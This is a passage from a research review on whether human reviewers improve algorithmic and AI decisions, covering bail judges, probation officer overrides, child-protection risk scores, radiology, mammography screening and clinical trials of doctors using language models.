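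The better group of judges overrode as often as the others, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference. The only background difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers suggest this is because policing rewards fast decisions, but the study included so few judges that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

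The researchers then used a version of Goldberg's test, which compares a person with a model of that person. For each group of judges, they trained a model to predict releases from the recorded facts. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Both groups departed from their usual policy, but only the better judges' departures contained more information than noise.

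The risk reports show some of that noise. Weaker judges were much less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people accused of violence against an adult or people whose files carried a warning from a pretrial officer, although both facts did predict misconduct. In the notation of the first section, these judges had plenty of U available but acted on ε.

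Judges also reacted to events in other defendants' cases. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates did not change. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, so what looks like noise in the courtroom as a whole affected almost only non-white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants stayed about the same, and release rates soon recovered.

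Weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, while better judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

These last findings don't necessarily show skill at prediction. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a low misconduct rate without predicting any better than the tool does. Angelova and colleagues read the pattern as good use of private information, since a judge has to know about an addiction to order treatment for it. It could equally mean that the better judges were better at helping people. Which explanation is right hardly matters to the court, but it matters a lot to an agency that wants to copy these judges, because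 adding information about addiction to software is easier than getting software to provide treatment.

### One judge in Wisconsin

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. A judge decided 1,891 first-arrest cases and saw a printout of the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, as measured by missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and 24 percent with it, but the share of people who had to post cash was about 25 percent in both halves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude that risk scores have so far made at most a modest difference to pretrial and sentencing decisions.

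More surprisingly, Ben-Michael and colleagues report in the published version, which uses interim data, that replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. Judges made every decision in this trial, so the researchers can give only a range for the difference on each outcome. The ranges are fairly narrow because the judge was more lenient than the tool in most disagreements. In 357 cases the tool recommended cash and the judge asked for a signature, so the court could see how those people behaved. The judge demanded cash in only 159 cases where the tool recommended a signature.

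In nearly all the comparisons, the tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. It was mostly unclear whether the tool would also have missed fewer of the people who went on to offend. Whether the judge did better than the tool therefore depends on how bad an unnecessary bail order is. The judge did better if an unnecessary order is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is later arrested for violence. For missed court dates, an unnecessary order has to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below those values the data do not show which was better, and they do not favour the tool at any value.

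The Wisconsin study conflicts less with the mid-Atlantic study than it seems to, because it tests the tool together with its cutoff. The tool recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, and the judge demanded it from 25 percent. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 defendants, 10 would commit a crime if released on a signature.

| | Must post cash | Of whom would offend | Unnecessary orders | Missed offenders | Total errors |
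|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Tool, strict cutoff | 36 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Tool, judge's cutoff | 25 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The tool makes seven more errors than the judge when it uses its own cutoff, but two fewer when it uses the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the first two rows in their Wisconsin study, and Angelova and colleagues compared the first and third. A county that has already fixed its cutoff needs the Wisconsin comparison, because its defendants would face that cutoff. A county still choosing a cutoff would learn more from Angelova and colleagues' comparison.

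The study also makes the tool look worse by scoring it against one outcome at a time, although its recommendation combines three risks. Only about 5 percent of people had a new violent arrest, so when that is the outcome, a recommendation of cash bail for someone likely to miss court nearly always counts as an error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the tool. The best rule they found was to show the judge the recommendation only when both main scores were relatively high and the violence flag was raised, but this lowered the error rate by just one percentage point. They then tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3, on the same recorded facts the tool used. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's and included more unnecessary bail. Llama 3 is now old and wasn't given the affidavit or any information from the hearing, so this result is weak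 evidence of how a current model with the whole file would perform.

The result also covers only one judge. If judges' skill varies as much in Wisconsin as in the mid-Atlantic city, another judge given the same printout might have done much worse than the tool.

### Probation officers who raised the risk level

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined a much larger sample, 259,571 people on federal supervision across all 94 districts. Their probation officers had far more time with each person than a bail judge does. An officer scores each person on 15 factors, and the total, from 0 to 18, places them at one of four levels that determine how closely the office supervises them. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval.

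Officers changed 10.6 percent of risk levels, and about 99 percent of those changes were upward. Nearly half followed a policy that allowed officers to raise the risk level of people with sex offences whatever their score. Half were discretionary, so they are the better test of judgement. The table shows what share of people with discretionary overrides were arrested again within two years, grouped first by score and then by the level the officer chose.

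| Level | New arrest, by score | New arrest, after override | People, by score | People, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

The score separated these people well by their risk of rearrest, except for the handful it rated high. After the overrides, the levels predicted rearrest much less well. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random person who is arrested again has a higher level than a random person who isn't, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 for all overrides together, from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides, and from 0.66 to 0.51 for sex-offence overrides. The sex-offence figure fell so far because officers put 93 percent of those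 people at the highest level, which left little distinction between them. These figures cover only people whose level changed, so the effect on the whole caseload was smaller.

Officers raised people's levels to watch them more closely, and closer supervision may have prevented arrests. If so, a correct override would look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply to this objection that the overall arrest rate among these people is 15 percent however they are grouped. That doesn't answer it, because regrouping the same people can't change their total. An answer would require knowing how they would have fared without the override.

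A better comparison is between people whose levels officers raised and people with similar scores and backgrounds whose levels they left alone. The paper's statistical model implies that, among those left alone, roughly 7 percent of people at the low level were arrested, 17 percent at low/moderate and 27 percent at moderate. Among people raised from those levels, the rates were 7.4, 20.6 and 29.3 percent. So the officers may have picked out people who were slightly riskier than their scores indicated, and then treated them as much riskier. People they moved to the high level had an arrest rate of 21.7 percent, against about 37 percent for people whose scores put them there. Closer supervision could explain some of that gap, but it would have to be remarkably effective to explain all of it.

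The officers' written reasons suggest how this happened. The most common was substance abuse, cited in a quarter of discretionary overrides. More than half of the reasons involved things the score already measures, such as drug problems, criminal history and trouble with employment. An officer who raises someone's level for a drug problem that has already added points counts it twice. Other reasons had little to do with risk. Officers raised the levels of people who were new to supervision, or who had to wear a location monitor, because such cases take more work. Those overrides were decisions about staffing, so they are bound to count as errors in a test of prediction.

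People convicted of sex offences present a similar difficulty. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers want the system to err on the side of caution with them, and a new arrest of any kind is a crude measure of what these officers fear. But federal research has found that the score predicts reoffending for this group, and that many in it are arrested less often than other people on supervision. The federal system has since told officers to investigate a person's background thoroughly before assigning a level.

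Cohen and colleagues also review earlier studies, nearly all of which found that overrides made predictions less accurate. In a Canadian study of about 26,000 people, overrides weakened the predictions for every measure of reoffending. In one study of young people, officers overrode 74 percent of the scores of those with sexual offences, always upward. In a study of 3,646 people, officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and the predictions still got worse, so excess caution can't be the whole explanation. The mildest result came from Ohio, where staff overrode 7 percent of young people's scores and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

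### Child-protection hotlines

The evidence from child protection is more favorable to reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker hears an allegation, sees a risk score for the family and decides whether to send an investigator. For a time, a software fault produced wrong scores for some families, which let Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues compare the displayed scores with corrected ones. They found, as mentioned earlier, that hotline staff followed the score less often when it was wrong. Presumably something in the call or the family's file didn't fit the score. Reviewers should be best at correcting this kind of error, because it lay in the system's inputs and the worker had another source for the same facts.

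Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used four years of decisions from the same hotline to study racial disparities. They calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20 percent if the score had decided alone, which the county never allowed. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for things the score handled badly. The smaller gap does not show that workers chose cases more accurately, though an agency may reasonably want it for its own sake.

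The strongest study is a randomised trial of 4,681 referrals by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. Teams of workers decided which referrals to investigate, with a risk score available for only some of them. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had the score. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the selective labels problem barely affects this outcome. Injuries are also much closer to what the agency wants to prevent than later reports or court cases are.

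The trial shows that a score can help people make decisions. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so what the teams added to the score is again an estimate. In the earlier caseworker example, this would be like measuring the rise from 70 correct decisions to 75 but having to estimate the algorithm's 80. Serious injuries are also rare, so a 21 percent fall among a few thousand referrals probably rests on a fairly small number of children.

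### Why the results differ

Better information alone does not make a better reviewer. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the risk report before a video hearing of under five minutes, whereas the Wisconsin judge held a hearing and read an affidavit. That difference fits the idea that a reviewer needs something to add to the score. But probation officers knew more about each person than any of these judges did and still made the predictions worse, because much of what they acted on was already in the score.

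Judges have information that the data lack. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines judges' written justifications in Harris County, Texas, for cases that looked alike in the data but ended differently. Some records contained errors. Some defendants had crimes or custody in other counties that the local database left out. In other cases the judge had heard details that no field recorded, such as how badly a man had beaten his wife. The first two gaps would shrink if the county cleaned its forms and bought better criminal histories, and reviewers would lose the advantage they now get from filling them. The severity of an assault is harder to record in a form, although software that reads the officer's account could now capture some of it.

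Reviewers have more to correct when the tool is worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which leaves a lot of room for a well-informed person to improve on them. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 points and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. Reviewers at a hotline with faulty scores, by contrast, had real errors to catch.

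Child-protection teams may also have benefited from deciding as a group. When several people discuss a referral, one person's odd reaction has less effect, much as averaging several adjustments cancels some of their noise. A bail judge who has just heard about a murder has no colleague to point out that it is irrelevant to the next case. But in the trial, teams decided both with and without the score, so it can't separate the benefit of the score from that of the discussion. Team members can also persuade one another to make the same mistake.

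The effect of overrides also depended on which judges made them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the tool, and the better group lowered it by 1.5. Since the average was an increase of 2.4 points, the better group must have heard about a fifth of the cases. If the court had let only those judges override, misconduct would have been about a third of a point lower than with the tool alone. Stopping everyone else's overrides would have reduced misconduct far more, since the tool alone was already 2.4 points better than the judges' actual decisions. Even the third of a point is probably an overestimate, because it assumes the court could identify the better judges in advance, and the researchers could do so only roughly with more than three years of records.

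## What experiments show in medicine and other tasks

Experimenters can measure how well a system decides alone, because they choose cases whose right answers they already know and can run the system on them without a person. Researchers who study bail or probation have to estimate how the system would have done alone.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments combining humans and AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

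Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) ÷ typical spread of scores

Overall, people and systems working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, with a g of −0.23 and a plausible range from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores typically vary by 10 points, that is a gap of 2.3 points. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, and the measure includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. The combination did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. The systems usually helped the people, but an organisation would still have done better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

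The result depended heavily on whether the people or the system performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). The second result is the relevant one for an agency that buys a system because it outperforms the staff.

Two experiments by the same team show the difference. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and systems that were right 73 percent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the system, four points lower than if they had always followed it. On photographs of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the system. If the errors of people and system were unrelated, someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 88 percent on the reviews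 and 95 percent on the birds. Compared with the better of person or system alone, participants therefore gained nine of a possible 14 points on birds and none of a possible 15 on reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review works worst where staff are weak at the task, which is also where organisations most want an algorithm.

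### What the average hides

Nearly all the variation between the 370 results (97.7 percent, by the usual measure) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular workplace well. In most of the experiments, people chose between fixed options, and the combination did worse, with a g of −0.27. In the few where people wrote or drew something, g was 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero.

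The systems are also old by now. A weaker system leaves a reviewer more to correct, so human review probably looks more useful in these experiments than it would with newer systems. The choice of participants may make it look less useful. Some were doctors, but others were students or crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and experienced staff might review better. The main reason to expect review to help is that people may have information the system lacks, but in many of these tasks they had none. Someone judging a hotel review or identifying a bird, for example, sees the same text or picture as the system.

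The choice of baseline is also slightly unfair to the combination. When a person and a system are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This matters little when the system is far ahead.

Two years later the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents found 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI, and AI again helped (g = 0.53). Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a gap of 0.35, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

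So the loss has persisted through a change of technology and in an almost entirely new set of studies. It was smaller when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this difference in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

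A reviewer who never finds out which decisions were right can't learn when to trust the system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told any participants how they had done. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers.

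When participants got this feedback, the combination slightly outperformed the better party alone (g = 0.12), and when they didn't, it did worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the system also explained its answers: g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not it is right, and only someone who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations to believe.

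The evidence for this is thin. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and no experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues say that only such experiments could show that feedback causes the gain. In three studies with records of every trial, they also found that people learned to follow a better system over time, but only when the task offered signals of when the system was reliable.

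Even if feedback works, many reviewers, such as bail judges, can't get it on all their decisions. Feedback also doesn't always correct reviewers' errors. Sales forecasters learn the true figures within weeks, yet they kept raising forecasts that they should have left alone.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Medicine offers a better test of expert review, because doctors have skills and information that crowdworkers lack. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The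 AI never saw this history, so it was private information in the strict sense.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

Giving radiologists the patient's history brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the specialists' assessment. Giving them the AI's estimates moved theirs about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but made no significant difference to their accuracy on average because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had been confident, often correctly, that nothing was wrong.

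More information should never hurt someone who uses it properly. Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm to two mistakes, which are easiest to see in odds. Suppose one patient in five with a certain complaint has fluid on the lung, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with fluid as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The AI also reports 50 percent because it has detected the same shadow. Its report adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and ends up at 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

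The second mistake is giving the AI too little weight. A radiologist who counts its evidence at half strength multiplies the odds by two (the square root of four) and arrives at 67 percent. In this case the mistakes partly offset each other. But when the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, underweighting it discards good evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI's estimate too little weight can't be worse off for seeing it, because they move in the right direction but stop too soon. The harm comes from double counting, which can push a reviewer past the right answer or away from it. The radiologists' reports fitted a model in which they made both mistakes.

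Even ideal use of the radiologist's reading and the AI's estimate together would have raised the AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for risk scores, only to 0.88, from 0.85 for the AI alone. The researchers calculated that, given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate, and few to a radiologist who does. They add that many more cases would go to radiologists using the AI if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly.

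The specialists who set the standard had read the clinical histories, and because they were radiologists, errors common in the profession count as right answers. Both put the AI at a disadvantage.

### Dividing up the mammograms

Breast screening programmes have come close to trying this kind of division. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned women either to double reading or to screening in which a system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the system's findings while they read.

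In the first safety analysis, which covered 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. The difference was larger in later results. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading with AI, which implies that only about one mammogram in eight went to a second reader.

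Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, are a better measure, since they include those the readers missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of them, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show only that the new method was no worse.

A second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. The radiologists couldn't see its score. If the score passed a set level, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had seen anything wrong. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two.

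These are the most encouraging results in medicine. They come from real screening programmes and show that AI and radiologists together can do better than radiologists alone. But MASAI can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because it had no group whose mammograms were read by the AI alone. Its system also determined only how much human attention each mammogram got, not whether the woman was healthy, and a radiologist still looked at every one.

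### Doctors with language models

Researchers have asked the same question about language models in diagnosis and treatment, where doctors have to produce an answer from scratch. The early trials are now mainly of historical interest. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76 percent, barely above the 74 percent for those without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

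A follow-up trial, with 46 doctors in each group, tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. The journalist Shy Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that doctors with a chatbot matched the chatbot alone, and both beat doctors who had only the internet and reference works. This was better than the earlier trial, where doctors with a chatbot scored 14 points below the chatbot alone, but the doctors still added nothing measurable.

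Newer models have moved further ahead of doctors working alone. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1, more than a year old at publication, the records of real emergency patients at three stages of care. *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* (Shah, 2026) reports that at the earliest stage, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67 percent of cases, against roughly 50 to 55 percent for two experienced physicians. The lead shrank to between 2 and 10 percent as more information came in. The model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Adam Rodman, doubted o1 would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

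The best experiment on doctors with a recent model is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from harmful to essential. A plan lost marks for recommending inappropriate actions or omitting appropriate ones, and lost more when the consequences were serious.

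In the randomised part, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 (then the strongest model on the test), and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Doctors who used the model had fewer than two exchanges with it on average. It often suggested a good action that the doctor left out.

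Wu and colleagues also calculated that if doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone. This is a rare piece of good evidence for the enrichment argument's central claim, because it means the doctors had thought of useful things the model had not. However, the calculation favours long plans, since most serious errors in the study were omissions and a combined plan omits less.

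Other features of the scoring probably widened the gap between doctors and models. Language models had drafted the list of possible actions, and an automatic grader often counted a step as missing when a doctor had only implied it. A doctor who writes "treat and review" may well know what the review involves. The doctors also had only the written case, so they couldn't use anything they would have noticed when seeing the patient.

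### Trials with real patients

Two trials in Africa used language models in working clinics. In both, the health worker wrote a plan first and the model then commented on it, which reverses the usual order of review. The health worker still had to judge the model's advice and decide what to keep, so the trials test that part of a reviewer's job.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who train for three years, see most patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a model that checked their notes and raised alerts, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 percent of the rest. The two groups' patients were spread differently across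 the clinics. After the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The model may therefore have had a modest benefit or none.

The officers with the model did write better notes. Experts were also more likely to call their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings, or "red alerts", and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of the unjustified choices must have involved setting aside at least some good advice.

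Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a stricter test in two Nigerian clinics. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection.

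In response to the comments, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and their diagnoses for 41 percent, and they said the advice was helpful. The physicians, however, saw little or no improvement. The model's suggestions were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at accepting the ones that brought them closer. They accepted about a third of the nearly four suggestions per patient, which meant one or two changes each, and the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out.

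Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors to compare the plans from the written record alone. These doctors preferred the versions written with the model's help, but the physicians who had met the patients did not. The results from Kenya fit the same pattern, since notes improved there but outcomes did not clearly improve. A model may improve the document more than the treatment, which is a reason for caution about every experiment in which experts grade written answers, including the Boston and NOHARM studies.

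Both trials used models that are now old. The Kenyan officers had GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, and the Nigerian trial ended in May 2025. A current model would presumably give fewer bad suggestions, so a health worker who accepted them almost at random would do better. But newer models wouldn't obviously make health workers better at telling good advice from bad.

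### When the system is much stronger

In October 2026 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. A gap that large makes it hard for a reviewer to improve the system's decisions. Suppose a system is right in 80 percent of hard cases and a doctor in 40 percent, and their errors are unrelated. By the break-even rule given earlier, to avoid lowering accuracy, a doctor who disagrees with the system must be six times as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. The most discerning doctors in the seven clinical datasets were 4.7 times as likely.

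That calculation assumes that the system's remaining errors are as easy to spot as the ones it used to make, but they are probably harder. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the mammography study mentioned above, compares how often an older and a newer version gave their highest score to women who had cancer. For cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share rose from 87.1 to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, which were found between screenings, it stayed at about 45 percent.

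The new version improved only on cancers that radiologists could already see. If only the top-scoring mammograms had gone to a radiologist, the older version would have missed 129 of every 1,000 cancers that screening found, and the newer one 65. A radiologist who read every mammogram could catch these cancers. The newer version gave low scores to as many interval cancers as the older one, and radiologists had missed those too.

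A hypothetical example shows how this affects a reviewer whose skill stays the same. A system makes 10 errors in 100 cases. The reviewer catches five, mostly obvious ones, but changes two correct answers to wrong ones, so review adds three correct decisions. The developers then remove six errors, all obvious. The reviewer catches one of the remaining four and still spoils two correct answers, so review now results in one fewer correct decision per 100 cases.

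Errors can also be hard to notice when something is missing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions, such as a test that the system should have ordered and didn't. A doctor reviewing a list of suggestions can strike out a bad one, but has to think of a missing one independently, because an incomplete list looks as sensible as a complete one.

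Another model may be a better checker than a person. Wu and colleagues had models revise one another's answers, and this reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model, particularly when the models came from different companies. A weak final reviewer could make things worse, as one would expect of a weak human reviewer too. People still have one advantage, since Shi and colleagues found that paid raters' errors overlapped less with a model's errors than another model's did.

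The best argument for keeping a person in such a system is that some errors matter far more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare disasters. The best model that Wu and colleagues tested made a potentially severe error in 2.9 percent of cases. A doctor checking that model would read about 33 plans without such an error for every plan with one. The review would be worthwhile only if the doctor stayed alert through all of them and left them mostly unchanged. None of the experiments described here measured whether doctors can do that, and overall accuracy alone would not show it.

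People can also contribute by collecting information, which a stronger system needs just as much. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms that the physician had recorded instead of the health worker's, its advice improved, though this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Patients are often poor at supplying these facts. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, members of the public who used a language model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than those without one. The researchers attributed the failure to how users and models interacted. A clinician who knows what to ask and examines the patient can give a model facts it would otherwise lack. Models can ask questions too, so the physical examination is the part of this work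 that most clearly needs a person.

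## How the design of review changes the result

Most software for human review shows the system's answer first and asks the reviewer to confirm or change it. This saves time, but a reviewer who sees an answer before studying the case may never form an independent view. An agency can change this order, and it can also choose which cases reviewers see, how many people look at each one, and what happens when someone disagrees with the system.

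### Seeing the system's answer first

An early figure tends to pull later estimates towards it, even when people know it may be wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring. It differs from automation bias, which means accepting an output against the evidence. Researchers measure the pull by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

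If a pathologist thinks that 40 percent of the cells in an image are cancerous, a system says 60 percent, and the pathologist settles on 50, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight on the advice is one half. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means copying it. One half is the best weight if the two are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so being influenced is not in itself a mistake.

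Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The system's figure influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own first figures did, and on average the experts became more accurate. But experts who had been right alone sometimes followed the system to a wrong answer. This happened at a rate of about 7 percent, and earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the errors larger, apparently because hurried experts relied on the system more.

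In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI system's rating. They imitated the screen of RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and which officials reportedly contradict only 3.2 percent of the time. In their first experiment, 150 laypeople read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the chance that each defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. An invented AI system gave a rating that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. When the system was wrong, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing its rating were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged afterwards. When it was right, 63 percent of those who had seen its ratings judged both cases correctly, compared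 with 35 percent of those who hadn't.

Only 17 percent of participants endorsed the wrong rating when asked to confirm or change it. About 45 percent changed it to "medium", which was also wrong because the statements pointed clearly one way. An agency that checked only for rubber-stamping would miss most of the system's influence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists described in the previous section treated the AI's estimate as fresh evidence even when it came from a shadow they had already seen. Amin and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both do, using separate evidence, it is 83 percent. But if the system flagged the patient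 because of the same mark on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who counts both flags as separate evidence will think that a patient who is probably healthy is probably ill.

Amin and colleagues measure the overlap, written λ, as the share of the system's evidence that the reviewer already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the error variance. For a reviewer who ignores the overlap, the average squared error is

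1/T + 2λA/T²

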